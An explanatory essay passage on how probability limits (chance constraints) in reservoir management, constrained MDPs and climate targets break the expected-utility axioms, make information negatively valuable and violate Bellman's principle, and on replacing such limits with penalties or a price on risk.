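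The case for penalizing a violation rather than rejecting the policy is strongest when the policy barely exceeds the limit. Few people would turn down a policy that earned 1,000 units because its flood probability was 1.001%, especially if the authority had picked 1% as a round number. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a hard limit can be sharper than the problem warrants, and they recommend penalties for quantities that are preferences rather than requirements.

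But an authority that adopts a price admits that the limit was never absolute. At λ = 50, it would let the operator run C for an extra 30 units of revenue, and 1% would only be the point where charges begin. People who bought houses on the shore because they took 1% as a guarantee could reasonably object.

An authority could combine the two by deducting a fixed amount for any failure and a further amount in proportion to its size. With a fixed deduction of 50 and a rate of 20, C scores 70, D scores 50 and E scores 27, all below B's 90. The policy that earns 1,000 units at 1.001% scores about 950 and ranks first. The score still drops by 50 at the limit, but a large enough gain can outweigh the drop.

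## Why a ranking built on a limit is not an expected-utility ranking

Expected utility theory, the standard account of how to rank risky options, assigns each possible outcome a number, its utility, and ranks options by their average utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that a ranking has this form exactly when it satisfies four axioms. A ranking that puts policies within the limit above those outside it, and then compares revenue, violates two of these axioms.

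### The four axioms

Let P, Q and R be policies or mixes of policies. P ≽ Q means P ranks at least as high as Q, P ≻ Q means P ranks higher, and P ~ Q means they tie. The mix pP + (1 − p)R runs P with probability p and R otherwise.

- *Completeness*: the ranking compares any two options. P ≽ Q or Q ≽ P.
- *Transitivity*: if P ≽ Q and Q ≽ R, then P ≽ R.
- *Independence*: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged. For 0 < p < 1, P ≽ Q exactly when pP + (1 − p)R ≽ pQ + (1 − p)R.
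- *Continuity*: some mix of the best and worst of three options ties with the middle one. If P ≽ Q ≽ R, then pP + (1 − p)R ~ Q for some p between 0 and 1.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates independence with food. Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana. A coin that gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails should then be better than an equally weighted coin that gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails, whatever that weighting is. Continuity requires that some weighting make a gamble between an apple and chocolate exactly as good as a banana.

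At the reservoir, an outcome is a whole year's history, such as "no flood, six shortage days, revenue of 97". Each history has a probability under each policy, and a mix of policies averages those probabilities. The axioms restrict the ranking only because it has to cover mixes too. If it covered only the five policies, any order would fit expected utility theory, because we could assign the policies five numbers in that order.

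### Two counterexamples at the reservoir

Suppose the operator ranks passing policies above failing ones and orders each group by revenue. The ranking is then A, B, D, C, E. It is complete and transitive.

A ranking built on a limit violates the independence axiom of expected utility. Let M be the mix of 5/7 A and 2/7 C, which has a flood probability of exactly 1% and earns about 108.6. M meets the limit and ranks above A. Because A ranks above C, independence implies that replacing C with A inside M should be an improvement. But the replacement turns M into A, which ranks below M.

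The example works for any rule that ranks passing policies above failing ones and compares the passing ones by revenue, however it orders the failing ones. Even the pass/fail test alone breaks independence if it is treated as a two-level ranking, because A ranks above C but only ties with M. A penalty on the excess over the limit also breaks independence. With a penalty of 70 per percentage point, M scores highest at 108.6, above A at 100 and C at 95.

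The operator's ranking also breaks continuity. A ranks above B and B ranks above C, so continuity requires some mix of A and C to tie with B, but none does. If C's share is 2/7 or less, the mix passes and earns at least 100, so it beats B. If C's share is any larger, the mix fails and loses to B.

*Lexicographic Quasilinear Utility* (Nakamura, 2000) uses another version of continuity, the Archimedean axiom. If P ≻ Q ≻ R, some mix of P and R must beat Q and another must lose to Q, where each mix gives both P and R a positive probability. A, B and C satisfy this axiom, since a mix of A and C with a 1/7 share of C beats B and a half-and-half mix loses to it. But the ranking violates the axiom for H, A and C, where H is a policy that earns 105 with a flood probability of exactly 1%. H ranks above A, and A ranks above C, but adding any amount of C to H pushes the flood probability over the limit,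 so no mix of H and C beats A.

Bowling and colleagues give similar counterexamples for constrained Markov decision processes. In their counterexample to independence, a feasible option ranks above an infeasible one, but the order reverses after each is mixed half-and-half with a third option. The order of A and C also reverses if the operator mixes A with B and C with B. Both mixes pass, and the one containing C earns 110 while the one containing A earns 95. Their counterexample to continuity has two mistakes. It treats a history as infeasible when the first example requires it to be feasible, and it uses a tie with the best of the three options instead of the middle one. Their conclusion is still correct, as A, B and C show.

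### When one reward can replace several

In a Markov decision process, utility usually comes from a reward at each step. Skalse and Abate ask when a single reward of this kind can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards. The states, actions, transition probabilities, starting distribution and discount factor must stay the same, and the new reward must give the same order for all policies, including those that randomise. They prove that this is possible only if a weighted sum of the original rewards,

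R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + … + wₖRₖ(s, a),

also gives that order.

The proof represents each policy by its occupancy measure, which is a point in space. The policy's k original scores and its value under the single reward are linear functions of that point. The ranking depends only on the k scores, so two policies with the same scores tie and must have the same value under the single reward. The points fill a region with an interior, so one can move a little way from an interior point in any direction that the environment allows. If a move leaves all k scores unchanged, it must also leave the value under the single reward unchanged. That value is therefore a weighted sum of the k scores, plus a constant.

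No weighted sum gives the operator's ranking. M's scores lie 2/7 of the way from A's to C's, so any weighted sum that ranks M above A must also rank C above A.

Skalse and Abate compare their theorem to one that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 about combining people's preferences. Suppose that each member of a group ranks lotteries by expected utility, and so does the group as a whole. If the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. In Skalse and Abate's theorem, objectives take the place of people. But Harsanyi's theorem covers all lotteries over a finite set of outcomes, while a decision process can have infinitely many histories, and its policies can produce only some of the possible lotteries. Harsanyi's result doesn't hold in general under those conditions, so Skalse and Abate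 needed a separate proof.

Neither theorem requires the weights to be positive, so a weighted sum could also produce a ranking that favours floods. Ruling out such a ranking requires a further condition, such as respect for Pareto dominance.

Several results follow for the rankings that use thresholds:

- *ConSat*, which ranks by the main objective once a policy reaches the threshold, has no equivalent single reward unless the two objectives already order all policies identically, no policy reaches the threshold, or every policy does.
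- *MaxSat*, which counts the thresholds a policy reaches, has none if at least one threshold separates some policies from others. If each threshold is one that all policies reach or none do, every policy ties, and a constant reward is enough.
- Strict priority has none if at least two of the objectives are neither constant, equivalent nor exactly opposed.

The exceptions for ConSat are cases where the limit makes no difference or only the limited objective matters. MaxSat has too few levels to match a weighted sum that isn't constant. With two limits it has at most three levels, since a policy can reach none, one or both. The weighted sum takes every value between its lowest and highest, because policies can be mixed in any proportion.

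The theorem concerns the ranking of all policies, so a single reward may still have the same best policy as a constrained problem, if that policy is deterministic. But letting the reward depend on everything that has happened during the year wouldn't recover the operator's full ranking. Maximising the expected total of such a reward still maximises expected utility, and the operator's ranking violates the expected-utility axioms.

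### Dropping continuity

In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that if a ranking satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence, but not necessarily continuity, each outcome has a list of utilities instead of one. The ranking compares the expected values of these utilities in order, using each one only to break ties in those before it. Nakamura notes that the list may be infinite, although a finite set of outcomes needs only a finite list. Peter Fishburn's *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (1971) gives a simpler derivation.

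Strict priority satisfies independence because mixing each of two policies with the same third policy shrinks all the differences between their expected scores by the same factor. The first objective on which they differ stays the same, and the same policy stays ahead on it.

Nakamura's example is an investor who prefers the gamble with the higher expected return and, when those are equal, the one with the smaller variance. Variance isn't the expected value of a fixed utility, because it depends on the gamble's own mean. But when two gambles have the same mean, the one with the smaller variance also has the smaller expected squared return. The investor's ranking therefore fits Hausner's theorem, with the return as the first utility and minus its square as the second.

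Hausner's theorem doesn't say how many utilities there are or what they measure. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, describe a case with exactly two. They assume that one outcome, written o†, is so bad that any chance of it outweighs every other consideration. Their *Safety First* axiom states that for any two lotteries p and q over safe outcomes, and any ε > 0,

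εo† + (1 − ε)p ≺ q.

The ranking satisfies independence for all lotteries, but continuity is assumed only for lotteries over safe outcomes. Each safe outcome then has the utility (0, u), where u is an ordinary utility, and the unsafe outcome o† has the utility (−1, 0). The expected value of the first number is minus the probability of o†. The ranking therefore compares lotteries first by their probability of safety and, if that is equal, by their expected utility given safety.

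If a flood at the reservoir counted as o†, the order would be B, A, D, E, C, and the 1% limit would not affect it. Giving up continuity therefore leads to a ranking that gives safety strict priority, which isn't the operator's original ranking.

Strict priority and a limit can give the same best policy when the limit is zero. Shakerinava and colleagues consider a traveller who can take a short cut through a dangerous area. The longer route around it is best under both strict priority and a limit of zero. A positive limit, or a penalty on time spent in danger, can make the short cut the best route.

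For decisions over time, they add an axiom called *memorylessness*. After any event, preferences about the future are either the same as before or disappear altogether, so that all futures tie. If a safe event e comes before a sequence of events τ and doesn't end the process, the two utilities are

u(e followed by τ) = ( u₁(τ), (1 + u₁(τ)) r(e) + γ(e) u₂(τ) ).

Here r(e) is the event's reward and γ(e) is a positive multiplier that acts as a discount factor. The reward is weighted by 1 + u₁(τ), the probability that the rest of the sequence is safe. Nothing that happens after a disaster makes any difference. This assumption suits a nuclear meltdown better than a flood, because after a flood the operator still has to supply farmers and prevent the next flood.

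### Why limits can require randomising

With strict priority, a decision-maker never has to randomise. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that if there are finitely many states and actions and all the discount multipliers are below 1, some policy is best from every starting state and always takes the same action in the same state. Ordinary Markov decision processes have this property too.

A CMDP may have no such policy. In the two-state example from *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, if the probability of starting on the left is β and is at least 1/2, the best policy moves right from there with probability

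(1 − β)/β.

For β = 0.6 this is 2/3, and for β = 1 it is 0. The right action in the left state can't be worked out from the state alone, because it depends on how likely the system was to start there. Starting on the right leaves slack in the limit, which the policy then uses on the left. The post also cites a result from Altman's book that, with n limits, some best policy randomises in at most n states. The reservoir operator would therefore need random gate settings in at most two states.

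An expected-utility ranking satisfies independence, which implies that a mix of two unequally ranked options always ranks between them. This property is called *betweenness*, and it means that randomising can't beat the better option. The operator's ranking violates betweenness because it places the mix M above both A and C. It therefore also falls outside the wider class covered by Nakamura's extension of Hausner's theorem, which requires betweenness but not full independence.

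Failures of independence and continuity don't have to occur together. All four combinations appear among the ways of treating flood risk and revenue:

| Ranking rule | Independence | Continuity | Can a mix beat all its parts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge for every percentage point of flood risk | holds | holds | no |
| Strict priority for flood risk over revenue | holds | fails | no |
| Charge only for the excess over 1% | fails | holds | yes |
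| Passing before failing, then revenue | fails | fails | yes |

A limit of zero on the chance of an unacceptable event is a borderline case. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, discuss a ranking that places every policy with no chance of the event above every policy with some chance of it. Policies with no chance of the event are ranked by expected utility, and the others only by how likely the event is. The ranking violates full independence, because two safe outcomes of different value tie once each is mixed with the same chance of the event.

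But the ranking keeps the half of the axiom that Colaço Carr and colleagues call *consistency*: replacing part of a mix with something at least as good never makes the mix worse. They prove that when the number of steps is finite, consistency is enough to guarantee a best policy that doesn't randomise. The 1% limit breaks even consistency, since replacing C with A makes M worse. A is safer than the 1% limit requires, and this spare margin allows M to include C and still meet the limit. A limit of zero leaves no spare margin, so no mix that includes C can meet it.

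### Are the axioms or the limits at fault?

People who think rationality requires following the axioms can conclude that the operator's ranking is a mistake. Bowling and colleagues come close to this position. They examine Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single reward. They show that it holds for preferences that satisfy the four axioms and a fifth about time, and say that constrained problems don't always fit their notion of goals and purposes.

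Their argument is most persuasive for independence. Suppose the operator will toss a fair coin and run B on tails, and must decide now whether to run A or C on heads. Under the limit, C is the better choice, because the plan as a whole still passes and earns more. But if the coin had already landed heads, the operator would rank A above C. People on the shore would face a 1.5% flood risk from C in either case. It's hard to see why the chance of a tails that didn't happen should make that acceptable. (An operator with this ranking might even prefer not to see the coin.)

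One could answer that the overall probability has consequences of its own. Suppose insurers stop covering houses on the shore when the announced flood risk for the year is above 1%. Running C outright would then leave those houses uninsured, but running it after the coin toss wouldn't. The two cases have different outcomes, so someone who treats them differently doesn't violate independence. But the authority could then assign a utility to the loss of insurance and weigh it against revenue. The 1% limit would still matter, though enough revenue could justify exceeding it.

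Another reply is that the axioms are too strong for absolute limits. Continuity implies that if A is better than B and B is better than a disaster, some gamble between A and the disaster is exactly as good as B. Someone who thinks that no gain justifies any chance of the disaster would reject this. Shakerinava and colleagues give that person a consistent theory, though they concede that cases where objectives can't be traded off "may be less common in practice".

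This is a good defence of strict priority but a poor defence of the 1% limit. If floods were so bad that no revenue could make up for any extra risk, B would rank above A. But the operator ranks A above B, accepting 0.6 percentage points of extra flood risk for 10 units of revenue. The operator might instead believe that exposing people to a risk above 1% is absolutely wrong. That belief is about probabilities rather than floods, and it requires giving up independence as well as continuity.

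A third possibility is that a limit is a practical device and doesn't express a preference. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* observes that real problems are often easiest to specify with several objectives. A limit then works like a budget. A family that rents a flat because it can't afford a house doesn't necessarily rank the flat above the house. An operator who cares only about revenue ranks C above M and M above A, and this ranking satisfies all four axioms. The operator runs M instead of C because the authority doesn't permit C.

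This removes the conflict with the axioms, but a limit can be a poor substitute for what the authority wants. Suppose the authority subtracts 50 units from a policy's value for each percentage point of flood probability and ignores shortages. B is then worth 80, A 60, M 58.6 and C 55, so the authority would like B best. A 1% limit rules out C, which the authority would want, but an operator choosing among mixes of A and C would still run M, which the authority thinks is worse than A.

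If the limit is only a restriction on choice, it also gives no guidance when every available policy breaks it. An operator who cares only about revenue would then choose D. To prevent that, the authority would have to rank the failing policies. That ranking would express a preference, and whether it should satisfy the axioms would again be in question.

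## What happens to a limit when new information arrives

Policy A's flood probability of 0.8% is an average over years that the operator can't tell apart in advance. Suppose one year in ten brings heavy snow. Under A, the probability of a flood is 5.3% in those years and 0.3% in the others. The average is 0.1 × 5.3% + 0.9 × 0.3% = 0.8%, so A meets the limit.

Now a survey team starts measuring the snow each December. A still meets the 1% limit in nine years out of ten, but exceeds it by a factor of five after heavy snow. The survey changes neither the dam nor the weather. Whether A is acceptable depends on whether the limit applies before or after the survey, and an authority that wrote "at most 1%" may never have considered this.

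### A forecast with a negative value

A simpler case shows the consequences of each answer. One decade in ten is wet. The lake is certain to flood in a wet decade unless the operator builds a barrier, which costs 10, and it can't flood in a dry decade. The limit on the probability of a flood during the decade is 10%.

An operator who doesn't know which kind of decade is coming can choose to do nothing. The flood probability is then exactly 10%, which meets the limit, and the cost is 0.

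Suppose the operator now gets a free and perfect forecast of whether the decade will be wet or dry, and the authority applies the limit after the forecast. In a dry decade, doing nothing still meets the limit. In a wet decade, the flood probability without a barrier is 100%, so the barrier is compulsory. The expected cost is 0.1 × 10 = 1.

The *value of information* is how much the information improves the expected result of the best permitted plan. Here it is −1, so an operator who cared only about cost would pay up to 1 to avoid hearing the forecast.

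A free forecast can't lower the expected utility of someone who maximises it, because they can always ignore the forecast and act as before. The limit takes this option away from the operator, because ignoring the forecast means doing nothing in a wet decade, and the limit forbids that once the operator knows the decade will be wet.

The forecast has also prevented every flood, but the calculation omits this benefit because the objective counts only the cost of the barrier. If a flood did damage worth 30, doing nothing without a forecast would have an expected cost of 3. With the forecast, the operator would build only in wet decades, at an expected cost of 1, so the forecast would be worth 2.

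An imperfect forecast can do less harm than a perfect one, or more:

| Forecast | Chance of a warning | Flood probability after a warning | Flood probability after no warning | Expected cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns in half of wet decades, never in dry ones | 5% | 100% | 5.3% | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Perfect | 10% | 100% | 0% | 1 | −1 |
| Warns in all wet decades and a tenth of dry ones | 19% | 52.6% | 0% | 1.9 | −1.9 |

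The flood probabilities assume no barrier. With the first forecast, the operator misses half of the wet decades, but the flood risk after no warning is below 10%, so the operator doesn't need a barrier in that case. With the last forecast, the operator has to build a barrier after false alarms too.

The forecast's value also depends on the limit. If the limit were 5%, an operator without a forecast could not meet it by doing nothing. The operator would have to build the barrier every time, at a cost of 10, or toss a coin each decade to decide whether to build, at an expected cost of 5. A perfect forecast would reduce the cost to 1, so it would be worth 9 compared with always building, or 4 compared with tossing a coin.

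### Applying the limit to the whole plan

The authority could instead apply the limit to the whole plan, which is the rule for what the operator will do after each possible forecast. The plan "do nothing, whatever the forecast" has a flood probability of 10% and a cost of 0. It meets the limit, and the forecast is worth 0 instead of −1. Information can never do harm when the limit is applied this way, because a plan that ignores it has the same overall flood probability as before.

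But in a wet decade, the operator knows the lake will flood and could prevent it for 10, yet complies with the limit by doing nothing. The people on the shore would be told that their flood is acceptable because the decade might have been dry.

The operator also has to settle the plan before the forecast and then stick to it. If the operator rechecked the 10% limit on flood probability after a wet forecast, doing nothing would fail.

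Which reading makes sense depends on the purpose of the limit. An insurer covering a hundred such lakes might want to keep the expected number of floods per decade down to ten, and for that purpose the limit should apply to the plan as a whole. If the limit is meant to protect particular people from a danger the operator knows about, it should apply after the forecast. Its value then matters much less. After a perfect forecast, the flood probability is always 0 or 100%, so limits of 1%, 10% and 60% all amount to a ban on floods.

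### The dispute over Blau's dilemma

In *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, Blau (1974) gave an example of this kind for chance-constrained programming, the branch of optimisation that puts limits on probabilities. In his example, a sample of information has a negative value and perfect information has an even lower one, as in the first two rows of the table. He called this "an apparent dilemma" and suggested a resolution.

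Abraham Charnes and William Cooper, who had introduced chance-constrained programming in 1959, replied the next year in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1975). They separate the negative values from the odd ordering, in which perfect information is worth less than a sample. They say Blau "believes" both to be a dilemma, and complain that he hints at wider objections to their approach without developing them.

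A later and harsher criticism came from Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981). In *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, they compare the method with stochastic programming with recourse, in which the planner makes a first decision, sees what happens and then pays to put things right. They develop a distinction between mathematical and economic equivalence, which they credit to Garstka. In the barrier example, a limit of 10% and a flood damage of 30 both lead the operator to do nothing without a forecast. But a perfect forecast is worth −1 in the model with the limit and 2 in the model with the damage, so models that agree on the decision can disagree on the value of information. Hogan and colleagues conclude that chance-constrained programming is "seriously deficient as a modeling technique", and they found little evidence that people who used it took the necessary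 care.

According to Neubersch (2014), in *Value of Information under Climate Targets*, Jagannathan in 1985 replaced the limit on the probability of missing a target with a penalty proportional to that probability. With a penalty of 0.3 per percentage point of flood probability, the barrier calculation is the same as with a damage of 30, and the forecast is worth 2. Nau (1987), in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, reviewed the exchange that followed between Jagannathan and LaValle and used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to show how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming.

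If the limit is a law, a negative value may correctly describe the operator's incentives. A company that must recall a product once it knows of a defect has a reason not to test for one, and a regulator ought to know that. A negative value is more troubling when the limit is supposed to express what the authority itself wants. An authority that wants fewer floods should welcome the forecast, so a model in which refusing it is the better choice omits part of what the authority cares about.

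### Dependence on the starting point

The two-state example in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* leads to the same dilemma. When the chance of starting on the left is 3/4, the best policy moves right from there with probability 1/3 and scores 0.5 on the main objective. It meets the limit because the gain on the limited objective from starting on the right offsets the loss from moving.

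Suppose the limit applies after the system has started. On the left, any chance of moving breaks the limit, so the system has to stay and earns 0. On the right, it earns 1. The expected score is 0.25, half the score when the limit applies before the start. For any probability β of at least 1/2 that the system starts on the left, the best score is 2(1 − β) if the limit applies before the start and 1 − β if it applies afterwards.

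In both cases, the controller observes the current state before acting and uses no forecast. The cases differ only in when the limit applies.

Always staying is a best policy from either start if the controller judges each start separately, but not if the start is uncertain. For any β between 0 and 1, the controller can move with some positive probability, still meet the limit, and earn more than by always staying. So the controller can't find the best policy for an uncertain start by solving the problem for each known start and combining the answers, as it could without a limit.

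The best probability of moving also changes with β, so a policy chosen for one estimate of β is wrong for another. Similarly, a manual that lists gate settings by lake level may give the best settings for only one estimate of how full the lake will be at the start of the year. An operator who follows the manual but has a different estimate may break the limit or waste revenue.

### When the best plan stops being best

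Without limits, the rest of a best policy is still best from any state the system reaches along the way. This is Bellman's principle of optimality. It lets a planner work backwards from the end of a problem, and it means nobody has a reason to abandon the best policy halfway through.

*On constrained Markov decision processes* (Haviv, 1996) showed that a constrained problem can have a single best policy that violates Bellman's principle. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) go through his example in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*. The system has an even chance of entering region 1, where it spends 20% of its time in bad states and earns nothing. Otherwise, the controller chooses between region 2, which pays $10 per period, and region 3, which pays $20 per period but has the system in bad states 10% of the time. The limit on the expected share of time in bad states is 12.5%.

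Choosing region 3 would bring that share to 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 15%, which exceeds the limit. The plan must therefore choose region 2, where bad states are rarer. But once the system reaches the fork, it can no longer enter region 1, so region 3 is now within the limit at 10%, and it yields twice the reward. A controller who solves the problem again at the fork will switch to region 3, and a policy of always doing this exceeds the limit when judged from the start.

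Chong and colleagues rescue a form of Bellman's principle by changing the limit along the way. The limit that remains at a later state is

(original limit − probability of not reaching the state × share of bad time elsewhere) / probability of reaching the state.

At the fork, the remaining limit is (12.5 − 0.5 × 20) / 0.5 = 5%. Under standard conditions for optimality, the original policy is provably still best from the later state if the controller uses the remaining limit.

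The result resembles using up an allowance, except that the controller has to be stricter because of something that could have happened but didn't. If the reservoir operator had a fixed allowance of ten shortage days and had used six by June, only four would be left because six shortage days had already happened. At Haviv's fork, the missing 7.5 percentage points were used up by region 1, which the system didn't enter.

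The remaining limit can also become absurdly loose. In another example from Chong and colleagues, a person wants to be broke no more than 30% of the time on average and has a 1% chance of winning the lottery. If they don't win and live modestly, they are broke 20% of the time. The limit that remains after a win is then (30 − 0.99 × 20) / 0.01 = 1,020%. Nobody can be broke more than 100% of the time, so the winner could squander everything and the plan would still meet the 30% limit, because winning was so unlikely.

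Haviv's remedy applies the limit to every possible course of events instead of to the average. This stops the lottery winner from squandering the money. But no policy passes in Haviv's own example, because the system enters region 1 half the time and nothing can bring the 20% there below 12.5%.

Chong and colleagues propose limiting only what the controller can influence. The limit would apply in regions 2 and 3 but not in region 1, and the controller would choose region 3 both in advance and at the fork. This restores consistency, but the overall share of bad time is then 15%. If the original 12.5% limit was meant to protect someone, that person gets less protection, because they still bear the part of the risk that the controller can't influence.

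### A temperature target with a probability attached

The same problems have arisen in climate economics. Cost-benefit analysis weighs the cost of cutting emissions against the damage that the cuts prevent, but estimates of the damage vary so widely that the method has supported almost every degree of action. The alternative, cost-effectiveness analysis, is to set a target, such as keeping warming below 2°C, and look for the cheapest way to meet it. According to *Cost Risk Analysis* (Held, 2020), the 2014 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) drew on about 1,000 scenarios of this kind and estimated that a 2°C target would lower annual economic growth by 0.06 percentage points.

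No policy can guarantee the target, because nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate responds to emissions. Researchers summarise the response with the *climate sensitivity*, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Its probability distribution has a long upper tail, so the target must include a probability of being met, commonly a 66% chance of staying below 2°C. A target of this form is a chance constraint.

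In a simple model that Held uses, warming equals sensitivity times total emissions, with emissions measured in units chosen to make this true. In one of his examples, there is a two-thirds chance that the sensitivity is below 3.7°C, so to have that chance of keeping warming below 2°C, the world can emit up to 2/3.7 = 0.54 units in total. If it has already emitted 0.4 units when scientists establish that the sensitivity is 6°C, warming of 2.4°C is unavoidable (unless someone can remove carbon dioxide from the air), and no remaining policy meets the target. If they had found a sensitivity of 2.5°C, the world could have emitted 0.8 units in total.

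Neubersch lists three failures of a probabilistic target in models where decision-makers expect to learn:

- After perfect learning, the probability of exceeding 2°C is 0 or 1. To meet a 66% target in every case, policy has to keep warming below 2°C even for the highest sensitivity.
- Learning therefore makes policy more expensive, and since the model counts no benefit from a cooler climate, research has a negative value.
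- If the sensitivity turns out to be very high, no policy passes and the model gives no answer.

Some modellers avoid the last failure by cutting off the upper tail of the distribution. Neubersch objects that the tail is much of what makes the climate problem difficult. He argues that all three failures occur because a chance constraint violates the axioms of expected utility, which include independence.

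Held reports a reviewer's argument that nobody should ask for the value of information in a model that leaves out benefits. This avoids the negative value of information, but it doesn't help a government that has learned it can't meet its target.

### Planning without learning

Another response is to assume that no useful learning will happen. *Negative emissions to mitigate Earth system risks* (Gasser, Rezai and colleagues, 2026) represents climate uncertainty with 600 equally likely versions of the Earth system and compares two ways of planning. One finds the best strategy for each version separately, as if the planner knew from the start which version was real. The other finds a single strategy for all 600 that must keep a chosen share of them within the target, so the limit applies to the plan as a whole.

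For a 2°C target met with 50% confidence, the single strategy brings net-zero emissions forward by only three years compared with the median of the separate strategies. For 1.5°C, it brings them forward by 35 years and raises the carbon price in 2030 by 64%. No strategy met the 1.5°C target with 95% confidence.

If the target is impossible in some version, the separate approach fails for that version. The single strategy can still work, because it needs to meet the target only in the chosen share of cases.

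Gasser and colleagues give several reasons for leaving learning out. Decades of research have done little to narrow the estimated range of climate sensitivity. A modeller would also have to decide arbitrarily what scientists will learn and when. And learning would have to be very fast to affect near-term decisions, such as the carbon price in 2030.

These are fair reasons for planning today's policy this way, but they don't remove the inconsistency. Gasser and colleagues expect planners to revise the strategy as information comes in, and those who do will have to decide what a 50% or 66% target means once the odds have changed.

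*Moving targets* studies climate policy when the threshold for dangerous warming is uncertain, and finds that future regulators tend to relax earlier plans even when no new information arrives.

### From a limit to a price on risk

In 2011 Schmidt, Lorenz, Held and Kriegler proposed *cost-risk analysis*, which replaces the probabilistic limit with a penalty for the risk of exceeding the target. Because a penalty leaves every policy with a score, the method always yields a recommendation. It is also consistent with expected utility, so information never has a negative value.

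Their first version penalized the probability of exceeding 2°C, which works badly once the target can no longer be met. The next table compares a fixed penalty of 5 for exceeding 2°C with a penalty of 2.5 for each degree above it. It assumes a sensitivity of 6°C and an invented cost of 10(1 − E)² for holding total emissions to E units, where E = 1 means no climate policy.

| Warming | Cost of cutting emissions | Total with fixed charge | Total with charge per degree |
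|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0°C | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 2.4°C | 3.6 | 8.6 | 4.6 |
| 4.0°C | 1.1 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| 6.0°C | 0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |

While 2°C is still achievable, it has the lowest total under both charges. If the world has already emitted 0.4 units, the coolest option left is 2.4°C, which has the lowest total under the charge per degree. Under the fixed charge, the lowest total comes from no longer cutting emissions and reaching 6°C, because the charge is 5 however far the world exceeds the target.

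Neubersch, Held and Otto argued in 2014 that people who support a 2°C target would never accept this. They proposed an *axiom of sacrifice inhibition*, under which, if the world has emitted too much to reach the best level of emissions, the new best level should be the lowest one still available.

Held derives the shape of the charge from this axiom. Each further unit of emissions normally avoids less cost than the one before. If the charge for each further unit never falls, the total gets steadily worse as emissions rise past the best level, so the closest available level is always best. If the charge for a further unit falls somewhere, as it does after the jump in a fixed charge, the total improves again at higher emissions for some cost curves, and the recommendation can switch from a small overshoot to a very large one. To satisfy the axiom for every normal cost curve, the charge must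 therefore be convex, meaning its slope never falls. Held picks the straight line above 2°C because it is the least alarmist convex charge.

The axiom isn't right for every limit. Held points out that it assumes the 2°C target is a precaution and not a real threshold in nature. If an ice sheet were certain to collapse at exactly 2°C and nothing else were at stake, there would be no reason to keep cutting emissions once the collapse became unavoidable. For the reservoir, a charge that grows with the excess suits a flood limit if each further percentage point of risk does more harm, but not if the limit marks the level at which the dam bursts.

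### The formula and its calibration

The version of Neubersch, Held and Otto chooses the policy that maximises

W = Σₜ Σₛ pₛ [U(t, s) − β R(T(t, s))] e^(−δt), where R(T) = max(T − 2°C, 0).

Here t is time, s is a possible value of the climate sensitivity and pₛ is its probability. U is the utility from consumption, T is the warming, δ is a discount rate and β is the price of risk. Apart from discounting, a year at 3°C counts the same as two years at 2.5°C, since both add one *degree year*.

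Neubersch, Held and Otto base the price β on the "likely" chance of staying below 2°C discussed in the United Nations climate negotiations. In the IPCC's vocabulary, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, so they run the model without learning and adjust β until the best policy has exactly a 66% chance of staying below 2°C. They then keep β fixed and use the same formula for questions that can't be answered using a limit, such as what to do after learning that the sensitivity is high.

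In their model, the policy with the calibrated price closely resembles the policy with the probabilistic limit until about 2050. Over the whole period, cutting emissions costs the equivalent of 1.3% of consumption under the limit and 1.5% under the price. The difference arises after warming has peaked. The limit provides no benefit from cooling further than is needed for a 66% probability of being below 2°C, so some fossil fuel use resumes and the temperature stays at that level. Under the price, every degree year above 2°C still has a cost in the cases where climate sensitivity is high, so the policy keeps lowering the temperature.

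Held proves that the two methods recommend the same policy if nobody expects to learn, all the important decisions come before the warming that matters, and warming depends only on total emissions. This is reassuring for people who have relied on the IPCC's scenarios, which came from targets. With learning, the methods recommend different policies. Held reports that perfect knowledge of the climate's response, available today, would save on average about a third of the cost of cutting emissions, which makes research well worth paying for under the price.

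Calibration makes the price agree with the limit in one situation but does little to show that the price is right in others. When 2°C is out of reach, the formula relies on an exchange rate between consumption and warming that the negotiators never discussed. They agreed to a probability of staying below a temperature, and many charges could reproduce that probability. A charge that grew with the square of the excess would also satisfy the axiom and could have the same 66% calibration, but the recommended action would be stronger when the sensitivity was high.

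### Delay and long tails

A price also changes what happens if governments wait. With a fixed target, delay makes policy more expensive because emissions must then fall faster, and eventually the target becomes impossible to meet. Roth, Neubersch and Held found in 2015 that, with a price, delay instead lowers spending on emission cuts. The chance of staying below 2°C falls, and climate risk rises three- to fourfold if the delay lasts until 2050.

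The result depends on keeping β at the value that fits the original starting date. If governments insisted on 66% again after the delay, they would need a higher β and much higher spending. A government that wanted to weaken its policy could therefore delay and then use the formula to justify spending less. The total would still include the added risk, but people would have to check it to notice.

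Held found a further problem with very long tails. In his simple model, the best level of emissions E satisfies

U′(E) = β ∫ θ p(θ) dθ, taken over all sensitivities θ above 2°C/E.

The left side is the gain from emitting slightly more, and the right side is the added charge, which counts only sensitivities high enough to take warming past 2°C. One well-known distribution of climate sensitivity, from Roe and Baker, has a tail that shrinks only as 1/θ². With that distribution the integral is infinite, so any positive β would rule out emissions that put warming above 2°C for some sensitivities. Calibrating β to reproduce a 66% target therefore drives it towards zero.

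Suppose new evidence shows that extremely high sensitivities are less likely than people thought, but barely changes the likely range. The integral becomes finite, but β is still practically zero, so the charge disappears and abandoning climate policy becomes optimal in the model.

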